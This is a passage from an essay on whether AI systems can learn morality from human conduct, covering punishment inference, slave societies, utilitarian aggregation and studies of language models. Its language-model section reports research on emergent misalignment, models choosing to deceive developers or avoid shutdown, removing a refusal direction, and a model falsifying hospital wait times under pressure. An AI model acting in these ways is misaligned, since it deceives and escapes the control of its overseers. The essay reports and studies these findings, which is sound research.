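These experiments weaken the nativist argument, but they don't show that a machine could learn morality from nothing. The participants already understood what a rule was, and the experimenters told them which acts broke the rule. Nichols's theory also starts with a learner who has concepts such as agent, intention and cause. The size principle helps that learner choose between possible rules, but it doesn't supply them. People's preference for inclusive rules may come from evolution, earlier experience or both.

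That preference could matter a great deal for learning rules against harm. Partington and colleagues mention the Mbuti, who, according to the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. The experiment was about whom a rule binds rather than whom it protects, but the same calculation can apply to both. If half the bystanders in the corridor are foreigners and ten rebukes all follow the shoving of a local, the size principle favours a rule that protects only locals by 1,024 to 1. A machine without a strong initial preference for inclusive rules would adopt the narrower rule.

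Children also distinguish moral rules from conventions. In a standard test, a researcher asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened elsewhere. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) gives killing someone as an example of a moral violation and a boy entering a girls' bathroom as a conventional one. Research by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and others found that even young children think the wrongness of moral violations depends less on authority and place. A machine that learned this distinction would have learned more than local customs.

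An AI might learn that harming people is wrong from how widely people agree that it is. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use consensus to judge whether a moral claim is true everywhere or only relative to some group. In May's examples, people tend to regard "stealing is wrong" as universal and "don't marry your cousin" as relative, and on Nichols's account this is because they hear more disagreement about marrying cousins. Emotion seems to matter too. Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, reports that people treat disgusting acts, such as spitting at the table, much as they treat moral violations. An AI that identified moral rules by how upset people get might therefore group spitting with hitting.

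### When the wrong people get punished

People also punish those who have done no harm. A woman who reports that her factory is poisoning a river may lose her job, while the managers who ordered it keep theirs. Many countries have imprisoned men for refusing to kill in a war, or for having sex with other men. A learner that treats every punishment as a sign of wrongdoing will misread all these cases.

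People take punishment partly as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. People also consider who is sending the message. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) model an observer who assumes that an authority weighs its own gains and losses, the harm to the person it punishes, and whether the punishment fits the offence. The observer uses the authority's decision to judge both how wrong the act was and what the authority's motives are.

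In their first experiment, 358 people read stories about invented societies. In one, an authority catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". When the story described the authority as just, people thought daxing was more wrong if the authority punished it. When the story described the authority as not caring much about justice, punishment had only about half as much effect. If people already thought the act was harmless, they concluded that an authority who punished it was biased against the person punished and less concerned with justice.

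A calculation for the corridor shows why the observer's starting point matters so much. Suppose a guard punishes someone for reporting a shove. A fair guard punishes 90% of wrong acts and 5% of harmless ones, while an unfair guard punishes 50% of each.

| The learner's starting view | Chance that reporting is wrong, before and after | Chance that the guard is fair, before and after |
|---|---|---|
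| Trusts the guard, unsure about the act | 50%, then 90% | 90%, then 90% |
| Distrusts the guard, unsure about the act | 50%, then 59% | 20%, then 19% |
| Unsure about the guard, thinks the act harmless | 5%, then 12% | 50%, then 16% |

All three learners see the same punishment and reason correctly, but from different starting points. The first concludes that reporting a shove is wrong, and the third that the guard is unfair. Radkani and colleagues see the same pattern in reactions to American universities that suspended student protesters in 2024. Some observers concluded that the protests had broken campus norms, and others that the universities were biased.

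Sometimes a whole society approves of harm. In the American South before the Civil War, slaveholders whipped people openly, and other white people seldom objected. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 set fines and prison terms for those who helped people escape. If onlookers there had been as ready to object as those in the corridor, ten whippings without an objection would count nearly 8,000 to 1 against any norm protecting the victims. A learner in that society would see people punished for helping the enslaved and rewarded for returning them. It would probably infer rules against hurting white people and interfering with property, which would be a fairly accurate description of what white Southerners enforced.

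Consensus wouldn't necessarily correct this, because many societies accepted slavery for long periods. Olson argues that any system that relies entirely on other people's verdicts is right only by luck. The paper proposes a test in which researchers train a machine on ordinary moral judgements and then on the same judgements reversed. To pass, the machine should accept the reversed judgements about conventions but not those about harm. A learner that had only other people's verdicts would fail, and one in a slave society would already be learning from reversed judgements. Olson wants designers to build in a few basic principles, such as the worth of a human being, but admits that the machine might then only be deferring to its designers. Either way, it would not have learned those principles from behaviour.

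### Dissent, excuses and changes of mind

The record of a slave society includes more than the onlookers' silence. Enslaved people ran away, resisted and pleaded, and some who escaped, such as Frederick Douglass, published accounts of their enslavement. A learner that gives their reactions the same weight as the slaveholders' has overwhelming evidence that slavery hurt people and that they objected to it. Russell's machine is supposed to respect everybody's preferences, so it would have to count those of enslaved people. But that requirement comes from the designer, and the slaveholders would have rejected it. The written record also contains far more from slaveholders than from the people they enslaved.

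Victims' reactions can also help a learner judge whether a punishment is fair. A robber's victim has lost a wallet and wants it back, but when the police arrest two men for sleeping together, neither man has complained about the other. Like the third learner in the table, a learner that looks for a victim and finds none has reason to suspect that the authority is wrong, rather than the act. This check can miss victims who can't complain, including the dead, the very young and people who don't know that someone has poisoned their water.

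Dissenters outside the victims' group are informative because speaking out can leave them worse off. If it leaves them worse off by 5 units, an indifferent person with a beta of 1 would do it less than 1% of the time. A white abolitionist who risked prison therefore probably cared a great deal. But so does a fanatic who risks prison to call for a massacre, so willingness to take the risk is evidence of conviction but not of whether the dissenter is right.

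Excuses may be more useful. People seldom explain harmless acts such as crossing a room, but they go to great lengths to justify bombing a city. They claim that the enemy attacked first, that there was no other way, or that the victims were dangerous. This suggests that even people who approve of a particular harm think that harm in general needs a justification. Many justifications also rest on factual claims that a learner can check. Slaveholders said that enslaved people were content, but then they would hardly have needed patrols and a law to bring back those who escaped. A learner could reject the excuse on this evidence and keep the general rule that harm needs a justification. This is probably its best chance of correcting a society by that society's own standards. The method fails when the justification makes no factual claim, as when people say simply that outsiders don't matter.

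Concealment can also be evidence of wrongdoing, though it can mislead. The Nazi regime described deportations to its death camps as resettlement, which suggests that it expected people to object to the truth. But families who sheltered Jews also hid what they were doing. In both cases, concealment shows that people feared how others would react. The learner has to look at what they were hiding to learn which reaction was justified.

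Finally, moral views can change across a whole society. May discusses how American attitudes towards gay people changed rapidly across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. It doesn't look as though authorities taught people a new rule. May thinks a larger cause was that people discovered that children, friends and colleagues they already loved were gay. They then had to ask how they could respect a daughter's relationship while condemning others like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting all gay people.

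A learner could search for such inconsistencies before people notice them. In a slave society, it might find people who condemned beatings, broken families and forced labour except when the victims were slaves. But consistency alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. A parent can also resolve the inconsistency by rejecting the daughter, and a slave society can do so by treating more people as property. May's example suggests that affection for someone can overcome a general prejudice, but in Rwanda in 1994 prejudice prevailed, and many people killed neighbours they had known for years.

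The learner might instead assume that later views are better, just as the method that watches individuals improve assumes that a person's later behaviour is better. It would then count the end of American slavery as progress, but also Germany's turn against its Jewish citizens in the 1930s. The number of people who change their minds doesn't show whether the new view is better either, because people influence one another. May reports that people eat less meat when they hear that vegetarianism is growing, so a large shift in opinion may reflect the reasoning of only a few.

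A more careful rule would trust a change of mind if people had learned relevant facts, heard from the victims and were free to disagree. It would favour the change in attitudes towards gay people over the one in Nazi Germany. But the record of behaviour doesn't contain this rule, so the rule is another normative assumption. A learner also can't use a change that hasn't happened yet. In 1750 it would have had very little organised opposition to slavery to learn from, and today it has no record of what later generations will condemn in us.

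## Language models trained on the human record

Large language models are the largest trial so far of learning from human conduct. Developers train them on books, newspapers, court reports and much of the public web, so the record includes the shove, the rebuke, the excuse and the boast. But no step of the training estimates what anybody wants. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model goes through a passage one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be only part of a word) and adjusts its internal settings to make the actual next word more probable. It minimises

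loss = −(sum of log P(next word | all the words before it)).

A base model has had only this training. Pretraining is imitation learning on a vast scale, because it uses the record to estimate how people write, whereas IRL would use it to estimate w.

A good predictor has to cope with every kind of writer. Suppose a passage begins with a man shoving a bystander. If the bystander's letter of complaint comes next, the model should predict condemnation. If the man's message to his friends comes next, it may have to predict a joke at the bystander's expense. Ideally,

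P(next word) = sum over possible writers of P(writer | text so far) × P(next word | writer, text so far).

Training doesn't require the model to calculate this explicitly, but the closer it gets to these numbers, the lower its loss. Predicting the man's next move may also require some estimate of what he wants, so a base model may contain something like a separate w for each kind of character, without any of them being its own. The same training therefore teaches it to write both the condemnation and the words of the person condemned.

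Companies usually fine-tune a base model before offering it to the public as a chatbot, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. This post-training usually starts with conversations in which an assistant behaves well and continues with feedback on which of two answers is better. Some developers also train the model on written principles. All of this gives the model information about which behaviour is good, so results from post-trained models are only indirect evidence of what an AI could learn from human behaviour alone. Base models provide direct evidence, though recent ones are not a pure case because the web now contains text that other models wrote.

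### Killing people and killing time

Researchers in Darmstadt looked for moral judgements in text several years before chatbots became popular. They used embeddings, which turn each word or sentence into a list of numbers, or a point in space, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. As TU Darmstadt's *Developing a moral compass from human texts* (2019) explains, the team compared a question such as "Should I kill people?" with a positive and a negative answer. The score for an action is

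bias = cos(positive answer, question) − cos(negative answer, question)

where cos is higher the more closely two points lie in the same direction. The scores came out against killing people but in favour of killing time, and they favoured toasting a slice of bread over toasting a hamster. Nobody had labelled these actions as right or wrong for the system.

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, repeated the test with BERT, a newer language model. They compared the moral scores of verbs with a simpler measure of how close each verb lies to pleasant or unpleasant words. The correlation was 0.73 with the older embeddings and 0.88 with BERT's. Both measures come from text, so the correlation shows that they are consistent with each other, not that either matches people's considered judgements. It also suggests that the moral score may largely reflect how close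 a verb lies to unpleasant words. That would be a poor guide to morality, because earlier researchers had found that embeddings placed African American men's names closer to unpleasant words than they placed white people's names.

The developers of Delphi, a system that answers moral questions, taught it more directly, by training it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. The judgements came from existing collections labelled by crowdworkers (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). People had already supplied the verdicts, so Delphi tested whether a machine could extend them to new cases. Critics also questioned what those verdicts were about. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk with a soy allergy and told Mormons not to drink coffee. Delphi was using the same few words for medical advice, religious rules and moral judgements.

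### What base models judge before safety training

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested four base models, the largest with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was asked whether 2,024 claims from Delphi's training data, which crowdworkers had judged, were true or false. One claim was that it is polite to quit a job without notice. The smallest Llama model did barely better than chance, while the largest agreed with the crowdworkers about 75% of the time. The post-trained versions of the same models did better, by about 8 percentage points for the Llamas.

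A base model may answer a question badly even if it could predict the right answer, because the text could continue in the voice of someone who gets it wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used a method that looks for answers that fit together, without any person supplying them. It starts with a few random labels, proposes labels for further claims, and tends to keep a change if the model can then predict each label more easily from all the others. It also removes contradictions. For every model, the resulting labels agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time, more often than the post-trained versions did when asked directly.

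A second set of questions included a description of feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, with the statement that this was clearly wrong. For everyday cases like this, the method raised the smallest Llama's accuracy from 65% to 86% and Mistral's from 67% to 96%. It helped less when the model had to choose the more pleasant of two experiences, raising Mistral's accuracy only from 49% to 60%. The everyday cases were easy because they included only those on which annotators agreed. Both sets of questions had been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the answers.

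Even so, this is the best evidence that base models can tell what people condemn. It also shows why text is so much more useful than silent footage, since text contains its own labels, at least for what its writers called wrong. A set of labels with every true and false reversed might be nearly as consistent, just as Pan and colleagues' algorithm could swap good and bad behaviour until an expert answered a question. Here no expert was needed, presumably because the models had already learned what "wrong" and "true" mean from how people use them.

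Alizadeh and colleagues also gave the models statements about human rights, each in two forms, one about how the world is and one about how it should be. Across 213 social groups, the base models failed to affirm the right in about 12% of cases. They failed much less often when the statement was that, for example, poor people *should* have the right to own property. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have learned people's aspirations against prejudice. Some of the difference may just be accuracy, though, since in many places people do not have the rights they should.

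Other researchers have looked inside the models. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models and their post-trained versions. They averaged a model's internal activity while it read about one kind of moral violation, such as cruelty, and subtracted the average for other kinds of scenario. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with that moral concern lay further along the direction than other posts. The labelled posts did so in every base model for all five concerns tested (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). The separation was often modest, though every case scored above 0.55 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

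Post-training changed these patterns but did not create them. It sharpened the direction for care in one Llama model and blurred all five directions in one Qwen model. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that, in the smallest Llama it tested, post-training cut the total size of the response to moral sentences by 48% but hardly changed how the response was divided among the model's parts.

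Moral distinctions appear early in pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined a small model every 1,000 steps. After the first 1,000 steps, a simple classifier could detect morally loaded words in the model's internal activity. After about 5,000, it could also detect moral meaning that depends on how words combine, which a machine needs in order to tell "he hurt the burglar" from "the burglar hurt him". The classifier's accuracy levelled off near 97% for single words and 77% for combinations.

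In a model called OLMo-3, knowledge of what people condemn came from the human record, but refusal to help with harm came mostly from the developers' post-training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked the same kind of internal directions through the model's training. The moral directions had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, with a similarity of 0.999 on a scale where 1 is identical. The direction that controls refusal had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart in the base model, so post-training had built most of it. Removing that direction cut refusals from 25% to none in one test, while moral judgement barely changed (0.73 against 0.75).

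Base models also partly conflate moral goodness with good grammar and with economic value, as post-trained models do, according to *Value Entanglement* (2026). In one model, the direction meant to measure grammar correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of how moral a sentence was, and at only 0.14 with their ratings of its grammar. Such a model might therefore represent a well-written threat as slightly better than a badly spelled one.

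### Models that have read only old text

Some researchers now train language models entirely on text from before a chosen date. These models come close to the learner in a slave society, who has only the moral judgments of one period to learn from. Their training data also contains no text by modern chatbots.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a collection of Polish writing from before 1918, together with small models trained only on that writing. The researchers gave two of the models a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study and made up the numbers. When given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt named the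 topic, so they show that the models can produce this prejudice when prompted but not how readily it appears.

A much larger model, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people guess whether an AI would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Compared with participants who guessed a modern model's answers, those who guessed Talkie's became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today. Talkie also had some post-training to make it conversational. Yakura and colleagues warn that its answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed.

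Neither project shows a model learning a better morality than the one in its sources. The Polish models accurately learned the views of their period, including the contemptuous ones, and a lower loss would only mean that they reproduced those views more accurately. A base model's condemnations of harm cover the people whom the writers of its training text thought worth protecting.

### Adding and removing harmful text

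Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of adding abusive text to a model's training data, although removing it is an obvious remedy if such text teaches models to be cruel. They pretrained small models on the same amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, to make up 0 to 25% of the total. An automated tool then rated the models' writing for toxicity from 0 to 100.

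| What the researchers did after pretraining | Toxicity with clean text only | Toxicity with 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Trained it on an AI's preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Steered it weakly | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Steered it strongly | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, here away from toxicity, while it generates text. The model trained on more abuse produced more of it when untreated, but less after any of these treatments. It was also better at recognising abuse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model having plenty of examples, which they say leads it to represent toxicity separately from other things, so that suppressing toxicity does less damage to the rest. Strong steering still made the 4chan-trained model noticeably worse at predicting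 ordinary text. The benefit of adding 4chan posts began to shrink when their share rose above 10%.

Only the first row of the table concerns human data alone, and the copying objection holds there. More abuse in the record made the model more abusive, even though the model also became better at recognising abuse. The improvement in the other rows depended on people deciding to reduce toxicity. The same steering could presumably make the model more abusive if its direction were reversed.

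In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed a different part of the record, the text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, told each one that it was an AI assistant, and gave it situations with two options. One option was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

| Text used in pretraining | Misaligned choices | On topics the added text did not cover |
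|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

These are all base models. Other AI systems wrote the added stories and articles, so only the first two rows compare models trained on the human record alone. The filter in the second row removed text about AI and kept text about human crime, war and cruelty, yet the model made fewer misaligned choices. This makes sense if the model was predicting what an AI assistant would do. The web's most vivid examples of AI behaviour include HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and a model trained on text about HAL may predict that an AI will resist being switched off.

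Some of this effect lasted after both models went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But a model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary-text model, which is similar to Li and colleagues' result. Developers also can't count on feedback to erase what the base model learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the models that score answers during feedback training keep some of the value biases of their base models.

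Filtering malice out of training data would be harder than filtering out AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing data seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer can remove most virology papers without losing much else, but malice appears in novels, trials, history books and family quarrels, often next to the condemnation that a model would need to learn from.

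### From bad advice to general malice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots to write computer code with hidden security flaws. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that a model trained only on such code began to advocate enslaving humans and to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison in which Betley's team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared. The effect therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the code, not on the code itself.

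Vetter and colleagues reproduced the effect in four post-trained models. They fine-tuned each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open questions, thirty times each. A separate model classified 17% to 35% of the answers as misaligned, depending on the fine-tuned model and the subject. When they fine-tuned the models on good advice about the same subjects instead, the rate was at most 0.5%.

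The leading explanation starts with the many kinds of writer that a base model learns to predict. Post-training selects one of them, a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on harmful advice then makes a darker character more likely, because that character would be more likely to have written it. A version of Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen:

odds of a malicious writer = earlier odds × (P(example | malicious) / P(example | helpful)) for each new example.

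Suppose the odds that a writer is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious writer gives harmful advice half the time while a helpful one gives it 1% of the time. Each example of harmful advice multiplies the odds by 50, so after two examples the odds are 2.5 to 1 that the writer is malicious. When the flawed code is for a security course, a helpful writer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds don't change. Fine-tuning makes small adjustments to a model and doesn't perform this calculation, but the calculation matches both of Betley's results.

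Experiments on the models' internal activity support this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of internal directions, present before fine-tuning, that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data seemed to use. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Vetter and colleagues got 62% in one model by strengthening a single feature that normally responds to requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the pretrained model's internal activity to predict which questions would draw worse answers after fine-tuning.

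The persona account doesn't explain why the model should shift towards malice rather than incompetence, since an incompetent adviser also gives bad advice. An observer in the corridor has the same difficulty telling a lapse from cruelty. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) suggests part of an answer by linking misalignment to training a model against what it already represents as true. If the model represents the right answer, a writer who gives the wrong one looks more like a liar than a fool. On this view, emergent misalignment depends on the model already representing the advice as harmful, because otherwise it would have no basis for associating the advice with a villain.

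Bad fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that this happens alongside the shift towards a darker character.

Vetter and colleagues also asked where the dark characters come from. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features they had found. Many were about fictional villains, domination and coercive control, and others were sarcastic blogs and opinion pieces. Fine-tuning the models on these human-written documents produced few coherent misaligned answers. The highest rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. They then had an AI turn the same material into questions and harmful answers. After training on these, the same model gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time and was incoherent much less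 often. The misaligned rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents.

Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data has caused emergent misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, training on text about villains lets a model write like one, and training on examples in which the assistant itself behaves badly makes it more likely to do so. The evidence is indirect because all four models had already been post-trained, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

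Misaligned models can also report that they have changed. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models rated their own harmfulness at an average of 1.30 out of 5 before the bad fine-tuning and 3.21 after it. The higher ratings might be accurate, or they might only imitate how a villain would boast. Either way, the models could still describe harmful conduct as harmful after they had begun to engage in it.

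### Knowing, saying and acting

A machine can predict that people will condemn an act without that prediction affecting what it does, and language models make it possible to measure the difference. The results from base models concern what a model can predict or represent. What a model will say and what it will do when it has a task to finish are separate questions.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares what models say someone should do about another person's offence with what they predict people would do. The two answers often differed, and how much they differed depended on the model's size and post-training. The models' decisions about whether to report the offender closely matched people's, but the importance they gave to care, as opposed to values such as loyalty, tended to run opposite to the importance people gave it. A model can therefore reach the same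 verdict as people for different reasons.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares what models call right with what they choose to do. In one scenario, Dana works in the office of a hospital where emergency patients wait an average of 38 minutes. If the average were below 30, the state would pay a bonus that covers three jobs, including Dana's. When the model read about Dana in the third person and was asked which option was right, it consistently chose to report 38 minutes. When the instructions put it in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

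The study's main model was a post-trained version of OLMo-3. In 19% of the scenarios that tempted it at least some of the time, it usually took an action it had judged wrong. That share was 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure and 58% when an instruction ordered the model to do wrong. The gap between judgment and action arises partly because the model could reason before judging but had to act at once. Counting choices gives an uncertain estimate of the extra effect of pressure, from zero to 19 percentage points, but the effect is clearer in the probabilities the model gave to each option. Pressure had no detectable effect in the scenarios where the wrong choice would hurt someone who was absent, though there were only 21 of them.

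The comparison between models matters most for learning from human behaviour. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each post-trained the same Llama base model in their own way. Meta's version acted against its own judgement under pressure, and Ai2's showed no detectable gap. Both had learned from the same human record, so the record had not settled whether a model would act on its moral judgements. (Tice and colleagues' figure of 45% is the nearest thing to a measure of conduct in a model without post-training, and it depended heavily on what the model had read about AI.)

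The gap between models' moral judgement and their behaviour may be wider in practice than in short multiple-choice tests. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this gap grows sharply when models work as autonomous agents. In simulated companies, models that do well on tests of moral judgement have acted destructively when their goals conflicted or others put pressure on them.

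Reasoning before acting can lead a model to do less harm, but it doesn't always. When Reblitz-Richardson had the two models with a gap reason about the stakes before acting, they made fewer choices that they had judged wrong. In another set of scenarios, a written rule required approval, and following it would harm someone who wasn't there. Reasoning still moved OLMo-3 towards obeying the rule, as it did GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that had shown no gap in the main test.

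## From what people want to what is wrong

Suppose an AI had solved every problem discussed so far and had learned exactly what everybody wants, how strongly and why. It could predict who would shove the bystander, who would object and who would enjoy watching, but it might still not have learned that shoving the bystander is wrong.

The best argument that the AI would know that harming people is wrong starts with the bystander. The weight w measures how much a person who might shove the bystander cares about the injury, but the shove hurts the bystander whatever w is, and the bystander has good reason to avoid being hurt.

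### What victims do to avoid harm

Victims run, hide, fight back, hand over their wallets and pay for locks, and an observer can use what they give up to estimate the harm. Suppose bystanders who are certain to be shoved if they stay can leave by a side door, which takes extra time. Nearly all of them leave when the detour lowers their utility by 1 unit, and half leave when it lowers it by 6. If half choose each option, people find the two equally bad, so a shove also lowers a bystander's utility by 6 units. That estimate holds for any beta above zero and doesn't depend on what the shover feels.

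But the observer has to know how likely a shove is. In the ordinary corridor only 5% of people shove, so avoiding the risk is worth 5% of 6, or 0.3 units. An observer that saw people refuse detours longer than 0.3 units, and didn't account for how small the risk was, would underestimate the harm twentyfold.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the risks people take to get something are good evidence of how much they want it. In a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), edited by Sen and Williams, he gives the example of a person who risks death escaping from a despotic government so they can go to university. The same reasoning applies to people who fled slavery. If someone accepts a one-in-ten chance of dying for a nine-in-ten chance of freedom, gaining freedom must matter to them at least a ninth as much as avoiding death.

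Some victims can't show through their behaviour how badly they are harmed. A woman may stay with a violent husband because she has nowhere else to go. Sen and Williams write in their introduction that a person under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to desire freedom. A learner that looked only at what such people try to get would infer that oppression does them little harm.

Like the bystander's cry, even perfect evidence of this kind shows only that something is bad for the victim. To get from "this hurts the bystander" to "nobody should do this", the machine needs a way to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

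### Adding up gains and losses

The usual proposal is to add them. In the corridor, the shover gains 2 and the bystander loses 6, so the total is −4 and the machine should not shove. (The 2 is the time saved and nothing else. If the machine also subtracted the shover's own distress about the injury, it would count the injury twice.)

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known argument for adding. He showed that, under certain assumptions, the moral value of an outcome must be a weighted sum of its value to each person:

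W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is the weight that person receives. One assumption is that both individual and moral preferences follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The other is the Pareto principle, which in its modern form holds that if one option is at least as good for everyone and better for somebody, it is better overall.

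Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why these assumptions lead to a sum. In a simplified version of their example, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob get some fruit. Under one arrangement, both get fruit on heads and neither does on tails. Under another, Ann gets fruit on heads and Bob gets it on tails. Each has a 50% chance either way, so by the Pareto principle the arrangements are equally good:

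½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob).

If nobody getting fruit has a value of 0, the value of both Ann and Bob getting it equals the value of only Ann getting it plus the value of only Bob getting it. Anyone who cares whether Ann and Bob end up equal can object to this, because they are equal when both or neither get fruit and unequal when only one does. The Pareto principle is a claim about what is better, and no record of behaviour contains it.

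To justify equal weights, Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between societies who had an equal chance of being any person in the one they chose. Someone equally likely to be the shover or the bystander would expect to lose 2 units from a shove (half of 2 minus half of 6), and so would prefer a society where people wait.

The sum also needs a common scale. Behaviour shows how a person ranks options and what risks they will take for them, but it doesn't show whether one unit of the bystander's time matters as much to the bystander as one unit of the shover's does to the shover. If it matters only a third as much, the loss of 6 shrinks to 2 and the total is 0. Harsanyi accepted that no observation could settle this. He relied on the assumption that people react much alike once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on, which he called the similarity postulate. He argued that we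 need the same postulate to believe that other people have feelings at all. That is a reasonable defence, but the postulate is still another assumption that a machine can't learn by watching.

Russell's machines, whose set-up he calls an assistance game, face the same problem when they serve more than one person. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a blog post summarising the end of Russell's book, explains that he wants such machines to consider everyone because a machine loyal only to its owner might obey the law and still exploit every loophole at other people's expense. In Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, which prints Russell's reply to an earlier essay, Russell gives the simple example of an AI that maximises the sum of utilities for all of humanity.

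People who know that a machine is adding up their preferences have a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people choose and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone can mislead the robot by choosing an option they don't want, but they have to live with that choice in the meantime, which reduces the incentive to mislead. Victims' behaviour is unusually good evidence for this reason, because a victim who takes a detour of 6 units gives something up, while a bystander can shout without any sacrifice.

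### Five people who enjoy it

Now suppose five onlookers each get 1 unit of pleasure from seeing the bystander shoved. The total becomes 2 − 6 + 5 = +1, although the shove hurts the bystander as much as before. A machine that maximises the sum should now shove, and Harsanyi's impartial chooser, with an equal chance of being any of the seven people, would agree. With enough onlookers, maximising the sum would justify even a public torture.

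As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain Sen's objection to Harsanyi's theorem, the numbers in the sum need not be amounts of well-being. They might rise more slowly as people become better off, so that a loss to someone badly off counts for more. This raises the number of onlookers needed to make the shove right, but it doesn't remove the problem. Suppose all seven people start with a well-being of 9, and the value of a life is the square root of its well-being. Before the shove, the total is 7 × 3 = 21. Afterwards it is √11 + √3 + 5√10 = 20.86, so the shove is wrong again. But a sixth onlooker would make it right.

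Harsanyi's own solution was to leave some preferences out. He first replaced the preferences people reveal in their behaviour with what he called their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This corrects mistakes such as Ben's with the can of anchovies, but it doesn't rule out cruelty, so Harsanyi also excluded "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that our duties to other people come from general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice.

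Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, makes a similar proposal, which is to "zero out" preferences for other people's misfortune. A simple formula for a person's utility shows what this involves:

utility = own well-being + c × another person's well-being.

A positive c stands for kindness and a negative c for malice. An onlooker who gains 1 when the bystander loses 6 has a c of −1/6. Setting every negative c to 0 removes the onlookers' 5 units and returns the total to −4. If the shover is sadistic, it removes the pleasure but keeps the 2 units for time saved, because a sadist may also want to save time.

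### Who decides what counts as malice?

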